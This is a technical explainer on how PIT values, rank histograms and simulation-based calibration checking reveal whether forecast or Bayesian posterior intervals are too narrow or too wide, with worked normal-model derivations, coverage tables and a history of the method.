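# How the distribution of predictive quantiles shows whether uncertainty intervals are too narrow or too wide

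## What a predictive quantile is and why its values should be uniform

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution, called the predictive distribution, for an unknown quantity such as tomorrow's temperature or next year's inflation rate. This distribution implies uncertainty intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value with a stated probability. To check the width of these intervals, a forecaster can collect many cases in which the true value has since become known and calculate the probability that each predictive distribution gave to values at or below the true one. This number, between 0 and 1, is called the probability integral transform (PIT) value. If the predictive distributions were right, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bar chart of them, the PIT histogram, is flat apart from chance variation. Intervals that are too narrow typically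 produce too many values near 0 and 1, while intervals that are too wide produce too many in the middle. The same check works for a Bayesian model's posterior distribution for an unknown parameter, which can be treated as a predictive distribution for this purpose, although the term strictly applies only to observable quantities.

### One forecast and one outcome

Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow's noon temperature a normal distribution with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 2, and the thermometer then reads 23. The forecast's cumulative distribution function, F(y), is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below y. The reading is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so F(23) = 0.933. This probability is the predictive quantile of the true value, also called the PIT value of the case.

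PIT values have the same scale whatever the shape of the forecast. If the forecast for a bus wait is an exponential distribution with mean 10 minutes, and the bus comes after 4 minutes, the PIT value is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.33. This value can go into the same histogram as the 0.933 from the temperature forecast, even though temperatures and waiting times have no common unit.

The central 90% interval of a forecast leaves 5% of the probability below it and 5% above. For the temperature forecast, this interval runs from 16.7 to 23.3 degrees and contains the reading, but the central 50% interval, from 18.7 to 21.3, does not. An interval's nominal level is its stated probability, and its coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside it. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the true value in 70% of cases has understated the uncertainty.

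One case gives almost no evidence about this, because coverage is a frequency across many cases. The true value is either inside the interval or outside it, and even a correct 90% interval misses one time in ten. The reading's distance from the forecast doesn't help much either. Suppose the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 4 instead of the stated 2. A reading of 23 then has a probability density of 0.075 per degree, compared with 0.065 if the stated value is right, so it fits both almost equally well.

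### Why correct forecasts give uniform PIT values

Let Y stand for the outcome before anyone knows it, and suppose the forecast is right, meaning that Y really follows the distribution F. Let F be continuous. Choose any number u between 0 and 1, and let q be the point at which F reaches u (the largest such point, if F is flat there). Since F never decreases, F(Y) is at most u exactly when Y is at most q. Therefore

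P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = u.

A random number that is at or below u with probability u, for every u between 0 and 1, is uniform on that interval, which completes the proof. In the temperature example, F reaches 0.1 at 17.4 degrees. If the forecast is right, the temperature is at or below 17.4 degrees one time in ten, and the PIT value is 0.1 or less on those same occasions.

When F is correct, the PIT value is uniformly distributed whatever the shape of F. A forecaster can therefore issue a different distribution every day, wide in spring and narrow in summer, and the PIT values will all follow the same distribution as long as each forecast is correct. This matters because, as Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) stress in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, the true distribution behind any one outcome cannot be observed, even after the event. The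 PIT values can be computed from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives a short proof of the converse, that if Y is continuous and F(Y) is uniform, then Y follows F. So a forecaster who always issues the same distribution can get uniform PIT values only if that distribution matches the overall distribution of outcomes. When forecasts vary from case to case, errors in different cases can cancel, so uniformity is necessary for correct forecasts but not sufficient.

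Diebold and colleagues also proved that if each forecast in a series is the correct distribution for the next outcome given all the earlier ones, the PIT values are independent of one another as well as uniform. They are independent because each value is uniform whatever the earlier outcomes were. When forecasts reach further ahead, their PIT values can be correlated even if every forecast is perfect. For example, two-day-ahead forecasts from consecutive days share one day of unforeseen weather. For forecasts k steps ahead, the dependence can extend over k − 1 steps, according to *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007).

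The proof required F to be continuous, and rainfall forecasts are not: they put a lump of probability on exactly zero, where F jumps. The scores tutorial *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, which accompanies a software library for checking forecasts, has an example of the damage. It simulates a quantity cut off at zero and a forecaster who has the right distribution every time. With the jump ignored, about 19% of the PIT values land in the top tenth of the scale, because every outcome of zero receives the value at the top of the jump. The remedy is to spread such cases over the height of the jump. If F(y−) is the probability of an outcome strictly below y, the PIT value becomes

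F(y−) + U × (F(y) − F(y−)),

where U is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. With this definition correct forecasts give uniform PIT values again, and for a continuous F it reduces to F(y).

Even then the bars are never exactly level. In the same tutorial, a forecaster makes perfect continuous forecasts for 10,000 cases. Each of the histogram's 20 bars should hold 5% of the values, but they hold between 4.7% and 5.4%.

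### Coverage at every level in one histogram

The central 90% interval runs from where F reaches 0.05 to where it reaches 0.95, so it contains the true value exactly when the PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95. More generally, a central interval with nominal level c, written as a fraction, contains the true value exactly when |2u − 1| ≤ c, where u is the PIT value. For the temperature reading, |2u − 1| is 0.866, so only central intervals with a nominal level of at least about 86.6% contain it.

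| Nominal level | Interval for the temperature forecast | PIT values inside | Bars out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.7 to 21.3 | 0.25 to 0.75 | middle 10 |
| 80% | 17.4 to 22.6 | 0.10 to 0.90 | middle 16 |
| 90% | 16.7 to 23.3 | 0.05 to 0.95 | middle 18 |

Adding up the middle 18 bars of a 20-bar PIT histogram gives the coverage of the 90% intervals. Gneiting and colleagues therefore call a separate coverage table redundant, though they include one. If the PIT values are uniform, every interval whose ends are quantiles of the forecast has the right coverage, including asymmetric intervals such as "below the 80% point".

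Checking coverage at only one level can miss problems at others. Gneiting and colleagues tested a standard time-series method on 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. Its 90% intervals contained the true speed 90.4% of the time, but its 50% intervals contained it 55.6% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide. Coverage also does not show how the misses are split between the two sides of the interval. It is 90% whether 5% of the true values fall on each side or 2% fall below and 8% above. In the second case, the end bars of the histogram are unequal.

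This kind of agreement between forecasts and outcomes is called calibration. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, one forecaster knew the current state of the weather and another issued the same long-run distribution every day. Both had flat PIT histograms, but the first forecaster's 90% intervals were 3.29 units wide and the second's were 4.65.

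### Forecasts that come as a set of draws

Many forecasts have no formula for F. Weather centres run a numerical model forward from slightly different versions of their best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and treat the results, called an ensemble, as draws from a predictive distribution. Bayesian software usually returns a few thousand draws from the posterior. For these forecasts, the PIT value is replaced by the rank of the true value, which is one plus the number of draws below it. With m draws, the rank runs from 1 to m + 1, and a bar chart of the ranks over many cases is called a rank histogram.

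The true value's rank is uniform as long as the true value and the m draws are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same however they are reordered. With ties broken at random, exactly one of the m + 1 numbers has each rank, counting from the smallest. Exchangeability makes each number equally likely to have any given rank, so the true value has each rank with probability 1/(m + 1).

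The argument does not require a formula for the distribution or independence among the numbers. The true temperature and the ensemble members may all depend on today's weather, provided they depend on it in the same way. Exchangeability fails when the members vary less than the true temperature does, or when they tend to be too high. For a statistical model, a researcher can arrange for exchangeability to hold by simulating datasets from known true values. Any departure from uniform ranks then points to a fault in the computation.

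Ranks also show how often an ensemble's range, from its lowest member to its highest, should contain the true value. With nine members there are ten possible ranks, and the true value lies outside the range when its rank is 1 or 10. That should happen two times in ten, so the range is an 80% interval. With 50 members, the range should contain the true value 49 times out of 51, or about 96% of the time. A forecaster who treats the range of nine members as almost certain to contain the true value will find it too narrow even if the ensemble is perfect.

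It is tempting to turn an ensemble into a distribution function by giving each member probability 1/m and then to compute PIT values as before. This almost works. With 100 members and 20 bars, the first bar collects the values 0, 0.01 and so on up to 0.05, which makes six of the 101 possible ranks, while every other bar collects five. The scores tutorial notes the slightly tall first bar in its own plot and suggests a rank histogram for users who mind. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, has a neat alternative, which is to replace the rank r by

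(r − 1 + U) / (m + 1),

with U again a random number between 0 and 1. If the ranks are uniform, these values are uniform over the whole interval, and one can sort them into any number of bars. Whole ranks are less obliging. An ensemble of 10, 30 or 100 members has 11, 31 or 101 ranks, all prime numbers, which one cannot group into equal bars at all. Heinrich describes the result as identical to a PIT histogram of the ensemble's own distribution function. Strictly it is not, since that distribution has m steps and there are m + 1 ranks, but for a large ensemble the difference is negligible.

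### Where the idea came from

Statisticians used the transform in statistical tests before they applied it to forecasts. R. A. Fisher used it in the 1932 edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* to combine the results of separate significance tests. Karl Pearson (1933) used it in *On a method of determining whether a sample of size n* to test whether a sample had come at random from a known distribution. Egon Pearson (1938), in *The probability integral transformation for testing goodness of fit*, compared the tests that Fisher, Karl Pearson and Jerzy Neyman had proposed. He warned that intuitions from the normal distribution help little in choosing a test for a variable that should be uniform.

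Later writers more often cite a three-page note from 1952, Murray Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, which deals with several variables at once. It transforms the first variable by its own distribution function, the second by its distribution function given the first, the third by its distribution function given the first two, and so on. The transformed values are uniform and independent. Rosenblatt wanted to use this to test whether data fit a multivariate distribution. When the variables are successive values of a time series, the conditional distributions are one-step-ahead forecasts, so the theorem already gives the result that Diebold and colleagues needed 46 years later.

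*Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) introduced the use of PIT values to judge forecasters. Dawid named his approach "prequential", from "probabilistic", "predictive" and "sequential". Its principle is that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, not on the theory behind the forecasts or on what the forecaster would have predicted had things gone otherwise. PIT values meet this requirement. Dawid points out in later lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, that one can test them for uniformity and independence without knowing the process that generated the data.

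Diebold and colleagues brought the method to economics and finance in 1998, when banks had begun to forecast whole distributions of portfolio values. They preferred a histogram to a formal test of uniformity because a test that rejects the forecasts generally doesn't show what is wrong with them. Meteorologists had already proposed the rank histogram for ensembles three times independently: Anderson in 1996, Hamill and Colucci in 1997, and Talagrand and colleagues in 1997. Forecasters still often call the plot a Talagrand diagram.

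## Running the check on simulated datasets with known true values

A weather forecaster learns the true temperature the next day, but a statistician who estimates a drug's effect or a population's growth rate usually never learns the true value, and so cannot calculate its PIT value from real data. With simulated data, the statistician chooses a true value, generates a dataset from it, fits the model as if the value were unknown, and finds where it falls in the posterior. Repeating this many times produces a PIT or rank histogram. When the true values are drawn from the model's own prior distribution, which describes the parameter before any data arrive, the procedure is called simulation-based calibration checking (SBC).

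### The procedure

A Bayesian model consists of a prior distribution p(θ) for a parameter θ and a data model p(y | θ), which gives the probability of each possible dataset y when the parameter is θ. Bayes's rule combines them into the posterior p(θ | y). One round of SBC has four steps:

1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y* from the data model, with the parameter set to θ*.
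3. Fit the model to y* with the software under test, and take m independent draws from the posterior that it returns.
4. Record the rank of θ* among the m draws.

The statistician repeats the round many times, with a new true value each time, and plots a histogram of the ranks. If the software is correct, all m + 1 ranks are equally likely. For a model with several parameters, one set of fits is enough to produce a histogram for each parameter and for any function of them, such as a ratio.

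A small example comes from Stan's *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter of the guide to the statistical software Stan. The model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, and in one round the prior gives a true mean of 1.01 and a true standard deviation of 0.23. Four posterior draws of the mean are 1.07, −0.32, −0.99 and 1.51. Two of them are below 1.01, so the true mean has rank 3 out of 5. The draws of the standard deviation are 0.33, 0.14, 0.26 and 0.31, and only one is below 0.23, so its rank is 2. (Stan's guide, like most of the SBC literature, starts the ranks at 0 instead of 1.)

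The main drawback is computing time, because every simulated dataset needs its own fit. The fits are independent, so a cluster can run them in parallel. The number of fits needed depends on how small a fault the statistician wants to detect.

### Why an exact posterior gives uniform ranks

The joint probability of a true value and its dataset can be written in two ways:

p(θ*) p(y* | θ*) = p(y*) p(θ* | y*).

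The left side follows the order of the simulation, which draws the true value first and then the data. The right side reverses this order, drawing a dataset from the overall distribution of datasets and then a true value from the posterior for that dataset. Both orders produce pairs with the same distribution. So among all the rounds that produce a particular dataset, the true values follow the exact posterior for that dataset.

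If the software is correct, the true value and the m draws are m + 1 independent draws from the same posterior given the data. They are therefore exchangeable, so the true value's rank among the draws is uniform. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) gives a full proof along these lines, which shows that the ranks are uniform for each dataset separately as well as across all of them.

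The simplest case that can be solved by hand has a standard normal prior and a single observation y = θ + e, where the noise e is also standard normal. The posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, which is a standard deviation of 0.71. Its mean lies halfway between the observation and zero because the prior and the observation are equally informative. Now take the z-score of the true value, which is the true value minus the posterior mean, divided by the posterior standard deviation. Since θ − y/2 equals (θ − e)/2,

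z = (θ − e) / √2.

When θ comes from the prior, θ and e are independent standard normal variables. Their difference has variance 2, so z is standard normal. The PIT value is Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so it is uniform.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from the fact that the average of the exact posteriors over all simulated datasets equals the prior. Several later papers treat this fact as the basis of SBC. Modrák and colleagues showed that it is separate from the condition SBC checks by constructing posteriors that satisfy either condition without the other.

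The normal example has simple cases of both. Suppose a sign error makes the software return a posterior with mean −y/2 instead of y/2. The observations are symmetric around zero, so the average posterior is still the prior, but the z-score becomes (3θ + e)/√2, with a standard deviation of 2.24, and the ranks are far from uniform. Now suppose the software leaves out the prior and returns a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The z-score is then −e, which is standard normal, so the PIT values are uniform and the histogram for θ is flat even though the posterior is wrong. The average posterior has variance 3, while the prior has variance 1.

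### From posterior quantiles to ranks

Statisticians had long tested software by simulating data and counting how often the 50% or 95% intervals contained the true value. In *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006) replaced this count with the quantile of the true value, which checks intervals at every level. They estimated the quantile as the share of posterior draws below the true value, and proved that for correct software its distribution approaches the uniform as the number of draws goes to infinity. To test for uniformity, they converted each quantile q to the matching standard normal value, Φ⁻¹(q), and summed the squares. If the software is correct, the sum over N datasets should follow a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. They squared the values because some software errors produced quantiles clustered near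 both 0 and 1, and the positive and negative normal values would otherwise cancel out.

Their first example was a model of six groups with 133 observations in total. They simulated only 20 datasets and took 5,000 posterior draws for each. A correct program passed the check. They then tested programs with deliberate errors. One used the total of 133 where the formula called for the number of observations in one group, and its test statistics were extreme for every parameter. Another used 5 instead of 25 as the prior variance of the overall mean. Its test statistics were extreme for the overall mean and a ratio containing it, which pointed to the faulty part of the code.

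The difficulty was that the theorem assumes an infinite number of draws. With m draws, the estimated quantile can only be a multiple of 1/m, and it is sometimes exactly 0 or 1, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite. A correct program that returns 100 independent draws for each of 1,000 datasets should produce about 20 such cases. Talts and colleagues ran the 2006 procedure on a linear regression that Stan was known to fit very accurately, and the histogram of quantiles suggested serious faults. Simpson, one of those colleagues, recalls in *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018) that the project began as an attempt to compare Stan with an older program, BUGS, and that models they knew to work kept giving bad results. In *Cook et al spike at 0*, a thread on the Stan forum, developers reproduced the false spikes using only random numbers, by adding small-sample error and then rounding.

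Part of the problem was that the test assumed independent draws, as Gelman acknowledged in a 2017 correction, while the usual sampling algorithms return draws that resemble the ones before them. Talts and colleagues dealt with the rounding by using ranks, which are exactly uniform for any number of independent draws. In most of their experiments, they took 100 draws for each of 10,000 simulated datasets.

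Modrák and colleagues later extended the method by breaking ties at random, so that SBC also works for parameters with discrete values, and by letting the ranked quantity depend on the data as well as the parameters. Parameter ranks alone can't detect a program that returns the prior without using the data, because the true value and the draws all come from the prior and the ranks are therefore uniform. To detect this fault, they rank the likelihood, p(y* | θ), at the true value among its values at the posterior draws. In their example with such a program, the fault was visible in the likelihood ranks after a handful of datasets. They also added "checking" to the method's name because it measures departures from calibration but does not correct them.

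### Fixed true values

Gelman's blog post *Simulation-based calibration* describes a common practice of testing a model on simulated data by choosing one sensible true value instead of drawing values from the prior. According to the post, this needs fewer fits and tests the computation in the region that matters for the application, whereas most draws from a vague prior may fall elsewhere. But Gelman writes that without averaging over the prior, no general statement about calibration is possible, even if the posterior draws are perfect.

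Talts and colleagues illustrate the danger with the same normal model and a single dataset. The true value is 0 and the observation happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the true value lies 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 instead of 1 returns the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24, and the true value is then only 0.5 standard deviations away. Anyone who judged by this one case would prefer the faulty program. (The paper prints the two standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, which are in fact the variances. The argument survives the correction.)

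Simulating more datasets doesn't solve the problem if they all have the same true value. If θ is fixed at t, the z-score becomes (t − e)/√2, where only the noise e varies. The z-score then has mean 0.71t and standard deviation 0.71. The following table shows the resulting coverage, with a conventional confidence interval for comparison.

| True value t | Mean of z | Standard deviation of z | Coverage of 90% posterior intervals | Coverage of 90% confidence intervals |
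|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 98% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 63% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 0.71 | 25% | 90% |

The posterior is exact in every row. At t = 0 it looks too wide, because the posterior mean y/2 varies around the true value with a standard deviation of only 0.5, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. At t = 2 it looks biased, because the observations average 2 but the posterior means average 1, and about 98% of the PIT values are above 0.5. Pulling the estimate towards zero is right when true values come from a standard normal prior, because an observation of 2 then comes more often from a smaller true value with positive noise than from a larger one with negative noise. This reason no longer applies when every dataset is simulated from θ = 2.

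Averaged over the prior, the coverage is exactly 90%. Values near zero are common and have coverage above 90%, which offsets the low coverage of the rare extreme values. Fewer than 5% of prior draws are more than 2 away from zero. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) states that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not at any single parameter value.

The true values also have to be drawn from the same prior that the model uses. Talts and colleagues drew the true slope of a regression from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10 and fitted the model with a prior standard deviation of 1. The ranks clustered at both ends even though the computation was exact. In the one-observation example, true values with mean zero and standard deviation τ give z a variance of (τ² + 1)/2, which equals 1 only when τ = 1. At τ = 10 the standard deviation of z is 7.1, so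 the posterior seems far too narrow.

In classical statistics, confidence intervals are built to have the stated coverage at each fixed true value. The 90% confidence interval in the example runs from y − 1.64 to y + 1.64. It contains θ whenever e is between −1.64 and 1.64, which happens 90% of the time whatever θ is. The interval is 3.29 units wide, compared with 2.33 for the posterior interval.

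The confidence interval's coverage varies between datasets. When a simulation draws true values from the prior, the posterior interval contains the true value in 90% of the rounds in which y is close to 3, and the confidence interval contains it in 58%. A simulation at a fixed true value is therefore a proper test of a confidence interval, but an exact posterior can fail it.

Simulating from a fixed true value can still be useful. Gelman often simulates a single dataset from a reasonable value, because many faults are so severe that the estimates become extremely large or get stuck far from the true value. He also suggests a compromise for hierarchical models, in which many groups, such as schools, each have their own parameter and these parameters follow a common distribution. The statistician fixes the common distribution at reasonable settings and draws the group parameters from it. With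 many groups, one simulated dataset then contains many true values. Repeating the check with a few different settings shows how much the result depends on them.

### True values drawn from the posterior

A statistician who already has real data might prefer true values that are plausible given those data. Gelman proposed drawing them from the posterior. The statistician fits the model to the observed data, takes a posterior draw as the true value, simulates a new dataset from it, refits the model to that dataset, and sees where the true value falls in the new posterior. Gelman warned that one can no longer expect the usual coverage and suggested working through a simple case. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, including Gelman, 2026) did so for the normal model and found that an exact posterior fails the check.

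The z-score formula gives the result quickly. Let y₀ be the observation from the real data. Its posterior, from which the true values now come, has mean y₀/2 and variance 1/2. The refit uses the original prior and the new observation, so the z-score is still (θ − e)/√2. Its mean is (y₀/2)/√2, or 0.35y₀, and its variance is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4. The standard deviation is 0.87, whatever y₀ was. For y₀ = 0 the exact posterior looks too wide, and its 90% intervals contain the true value 94% of the time. For y₀ = 2 the mean of z is 0.71 and the coverage is 86%. (Cai and colleagues reach the same mean and standard deviation, although an intermediate line in their derivation, for a fixed true value, gives half of the correct figures.)

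The check fails because the simulation and the fit use different priors. The true values cluster around y₀/2, while the refit assumes that they are spread around zero and pulls its estimates there. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the variance of z is

1 − σ² / (1 + σ²)².

The variance is lowest at σ = 1, where the prior and the data are equally informative. At σ = 0.1 or σ = 10 it is 0.99, so the distortion of the spread almost disappears when either the prior or the data dominate.

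Cai and colleagues confirmed the result by simulation, using 200 datasets with 1,000 posterior draws each, and repeated the simulation 50 times. When the true values came from the prior, the mean of z was usually within 0.1 of zero and its standard deviation within 5% of 1. When the true values came from the posterior, the standard deviations centred on about 0.87, so using them to correct the interval widths would have made a correct posterior too narrow. Cai and colleagues are more optimistic about hierarchical models with many groups. If the data determine the common distribution precisely, the posterior draws of the group parameters, taken together, look much like draws from that distribution, so the mismatch is small.

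Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, draw the true values from the posterior, then refit the model to the observed and simulated data together. This amounts to using the posterior from the observed data as the prior for the simulated data. The true values and the fit therefore share a prior again, and the original proof applies with the observed data y₀ held fixed.

In the normal example, the refit to y₀ and the new observation y has mean (y₀ + y)/3 and variance 1/3. Write the true value as y₀/2 + d, where d has mean zero and variance 1/2. The z-score works out as

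z = (2d − e) / √3,

with variance (4 × 1/2 + 1)/3 = 1. The observation y₀ has dropped out, and z is standard normal.

Säilynoja and colleagues use a hierarchical model of 50 groups, with five observations in each, to show why this can matter. Such a model can be coded in two mathematically equivalent ways. The centred version samples the group means directly, and the non-centred version samples their standardised distances from the overall mean. Each version is hard to sample from with a different kind of data. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulated datasets showed no miscalibration in either version, but posterior SBC did. For observed data with very different groups and little noise, the non-centred version failed for the overall mean and for the spread between groups, while the centred version passed. For data with nearly identical groups and a lot of noise, the centred version often overestimated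 the spread. The prior produces few such datasets, so their effect on the overall histogram was too small to notice. Stan's warnings did detect the difficulty in this case, but they don't show the direction of the error.

Ordinary SBC can also indicate a fault where posterior SBC finds none. The same paper fits a predator–prey model to the Hudson's Bay Company's counts of hare and lynx pelts collected between 1900 and 1920. The priors allowed many implausible population histories, some of which were very hard to fit. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 datasets and indicated a possible fault in the ranks of the likelihood. Posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500 datasets and found no fault. Faults elsewhere in the prior matter little to someone who only wants to analyse these pelt counts.

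A limitation of posterior SBC, as Cai and colleagues point out, is that it checks a fit to the observed and simulated data combined, whereas the statistician will report the fit to the observed data alone. Säilynoja and colleagues reply, in effect, that errors in that fit would also show up, because the true values would then come from the wrong distribution, and the errors in the two fits are very unlikely to match.

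That seems right for sampling errors but not for every programming error. If the program has the wrong prior but otherwise computes exactly, the true values come from a posterior based on that prior and the refit uses the same prior, so the ranks are still uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the model code is correct. Ordinary SBC can catch this error because separate code draws the true values. It did so when Cook and colleagues deliberately used a prior variance of 5 instead of 25.

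### What the simulation leaves untested

SBC compares the code that generates the data, the code that defines the model for fitting, and the algorithm that computes the posterior. Uneven ranks mean that at least one of these doesn't match the others, but the ranks alone don't show which. In practice, the statistician trusts two and tests the third. Someone with a new algorithm will try it on a simple, well-understood model, while someone with a new model will usually use an established algorithm and look for mistakes in the model code. The code that generates the data may also be wrong, although Cook and colleagues presume it is correct because it is easier to write.

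In ordinary SBC, the simulated data obey the model's assumptions by construction, so uniform ranks are no evidence that real data obey them. Suppose, in the normal example, that the noise in real observations has a standard deviation of 2, but the model assumes 1. The simulation also uses 1, so the histogram is flat. If the model is then fitted to real observations whose true values do follow the prior, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1.58, and the 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time. Talts and colleagues and Modrák and colleagues therefore both recommend combining SBC with checks on real data, such as posterior predictive checks, which compare the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model.

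A simulation can include a model error if the statistician puts one in deliberately. Stan's guide generates ten observations from a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution, and fits a normal model to them. The ranks for the centre of the distribution still look uniform. For the scale parameter, the true values are mostly at the low end of the posterior, because the normal model can only account for the extreme observations by raising its estimate of the spread. (The code that the guide prints for its correctly specified example also contains the Student-t generator, apparently by mistake, so anyone who copies it will see the failure.)

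Simpson suggests the same approach for models that are too slow to fit exactly. The statistician simulates data from the full model, fits a faster approximation, and uses the ranks to see how much error the approximation introduces into the posterior. Because this check compares the approximation with the full model, the result applies to real data only as far as the full model does.

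## Why narrow intervals give a U and wide intervals give a hump

The temperature forecast with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 2 puts a tenth of its probability below 17.4 degrees and another tenth above 22.6. If the errors actually have a standard deviation of 4, then 17.4 degrees is only 0.64 of those standard deviations below the mean, and the temperature falls below it 26% of the time. So 26% of the PIT values land in the lowest tenth of the scale and, by symmetry, another 26% land in the highest tenth. The other eight tenths share the remaining 48%, so the histogram is U-shaped.

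If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 instead, 17.4 degrees is 2.56 actual standard deviations below the centre. The temperature falls below it only 0.5% of the time, so the ends of the histogram are almost empty and the values collect in a hump in the middle. Forecasters routinely read the histogram this way, as in *SimCast-S2S* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting rainfall several weeks ahead.

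### The height of the histogram

Consider a thin slice of the PIT scale, from u to u + du. It corresponds to a small range of temperatures around y, the forecast's u quantile, and the forecast gives this range a probability of du. If the forecast has density p and the temperature really has density f, the true probability of the range is du × f(y)/p(y). The density of the PIT values at u is therefore

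f(y) / p(y),

a formula that Diebold and colleagues give for continuous distributions in general. The histogram is high wherever outcomes are more common than the forecast implied.

Now let the forecast be normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the errors be normal with mean zero and standard deviation sσ. The number s is the error ratio, the actual standard deviation of the errors divided by the stated one (it is also the standard deviation of the z-scores). Above 1 the intervals are too narrow, and below 1 they are too wide. With q for the standard normal quantile of u, the forecast's u quantile is μ + σq, and the ratio of the two densities is

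(1/s) × exp{q²(1 − 1/s²)/2}.

Both μ and σ have dropped out, so forecasts with different centres and widths can share one histogram as long as they have the same s.

The sign of 1 − 1/s² determines whether the density is flat, U-shaped or humped. When s = 1, the expression is zero and the density is 1 everywhere. When s > 1, it is positive, so the density is lowest in the middle of the scale, where q = 0, and rises without limit towards both ends. When s < 1, it is negative, so the density peaks in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. The density in the middle is always 1/s.

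The share of PIT values at or below u is Φ(q/s), which determines the heights of the histogram bars. The coverage of a 95% interval is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within 1.96/s of zero.

| Error ratio s | Shape | Share in each outer tenth | Height in the middle | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | hump | 0.5% | 2 | 99.99% |
| 0.75 | hump | 4.4% | 1.33 | 99.1% |
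| 1 | flat | 10% | 1 | 95% |
| 1.1 | shallow U | 12.2% | 0.91 | 92.5% |
| 1.5 | U | 19.6% | 0.67 | 80.9% |
| 2 | deep U | 26.1% | 0.5 | 67.3% |

In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) illustrate the top and bottom rows with standard normal outcomes and forecasts whose standard deviation is twice or half the correct value. They call the coverage of the narrow forecasts optimistic and the coverage of the wide forecasts pessimistic.

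The U rises sharply at its two ends, while the hump spreads across the middle. With ten bars and s = 2, the shares from either end to the middle are 26.1%, 7.6%, 6.0%, 5.3% and 5.0%, so only the end bars exceed 10% and the others form a shallow basin. With s = 0.5, the shares are 0.5%, 4.1%, 10.1%, 15.9% and 19.4%, which form a broad, rounded hill. Intervals that are too narrow are therefore easiest to detect from the two end bars. Mild cases are hard to see. At s = 1.1, each end bar holds 12.2% instead of 10%, a difference that random variation can hide in a small sample, although the 95% intervals already miss the true value about 1.5 times as often as they should.

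When intervals are too wide, the histogram is more informative than the coverage of the 95% interval. Coverage is 99.1% at s = 0.75 and 99.99% at s = 0.5, and it takes several hundred cases to tell these apart by counting misses. In 500 cases, there would be four or five misses on average at s = 0.75 and almost always none at s = 0.5. The height in the middle of the histogram shows a much larger difference, at 1.33 for s = 0.75 and 2 for s = 0.5.

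The direction of the effect does not depend on the normal distribution. Suppose the stated errors have any continuous distribution with its median at zero, and the actual errors are the stated ones multiplied by some s above 1. Every error moves away from the median, so every central interval around the median loses coverage and the PIT values move outwards. If the density is positive and continuous at the median, the height in the middle is still 1/s. The heights at the ends depend on the distribution. For a double exponential (Laplace) distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, each outer tenth holds 22% of the values at s = 2, compared with 26% for the normal. For a uniform distribution at s = 2, half the outcomes fall outside the forecast's range and have a PIT value of exactly 0 or 1, while the rest form a level floor at half the correct height.

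### The variance of the PIT values

The variance of the PIT values summarises how far they have moved towards the ends or the middle. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, or about 0.083. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) defines a forecast as underdispersed if the variance of its PIT values is above 1/12, overdispersed if it is below 1/12, and neutrally dispersed if it is equal to 1/12. Dispersion in this sense depends on the outcomes as well as the forecasts, unlike sharpness, which depends only on the forecasts.

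In the normal case without bias, the variance has a simple formula. Write the PIT value as U = Φ(sZ), where Z is standard normal. By symmetry its mean is 1/2. To find the mean of U², draw two more independent standard normal numbers, A and B. For a given Z, each of them is below sZ with probability U, so both are below it with probability U². The mean of U² is therefore the probability that A − sZ and B − sZ are both negative. Each of these differences has variance 1 + s², and because they share the term sZ, their correlation is s²/(1 + s²). A standard result is that two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both negative with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Subtracting the square of the mean, which is 1/4, leaves

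var(U) = arcsin(s²/(1 + s²)) / (2π).

At s = 1 the correlation is 1/2, whose arcsine is π/6, so the variance is 1/12, which matches a uniform distribution. The variance is 0.032 at s = 0.5 and 0.148 at s = 2. As s grows, it approaches 1/4, the largest variance possible for values between 0 and 1, which occurs when half the values are at 0 and half at 1.

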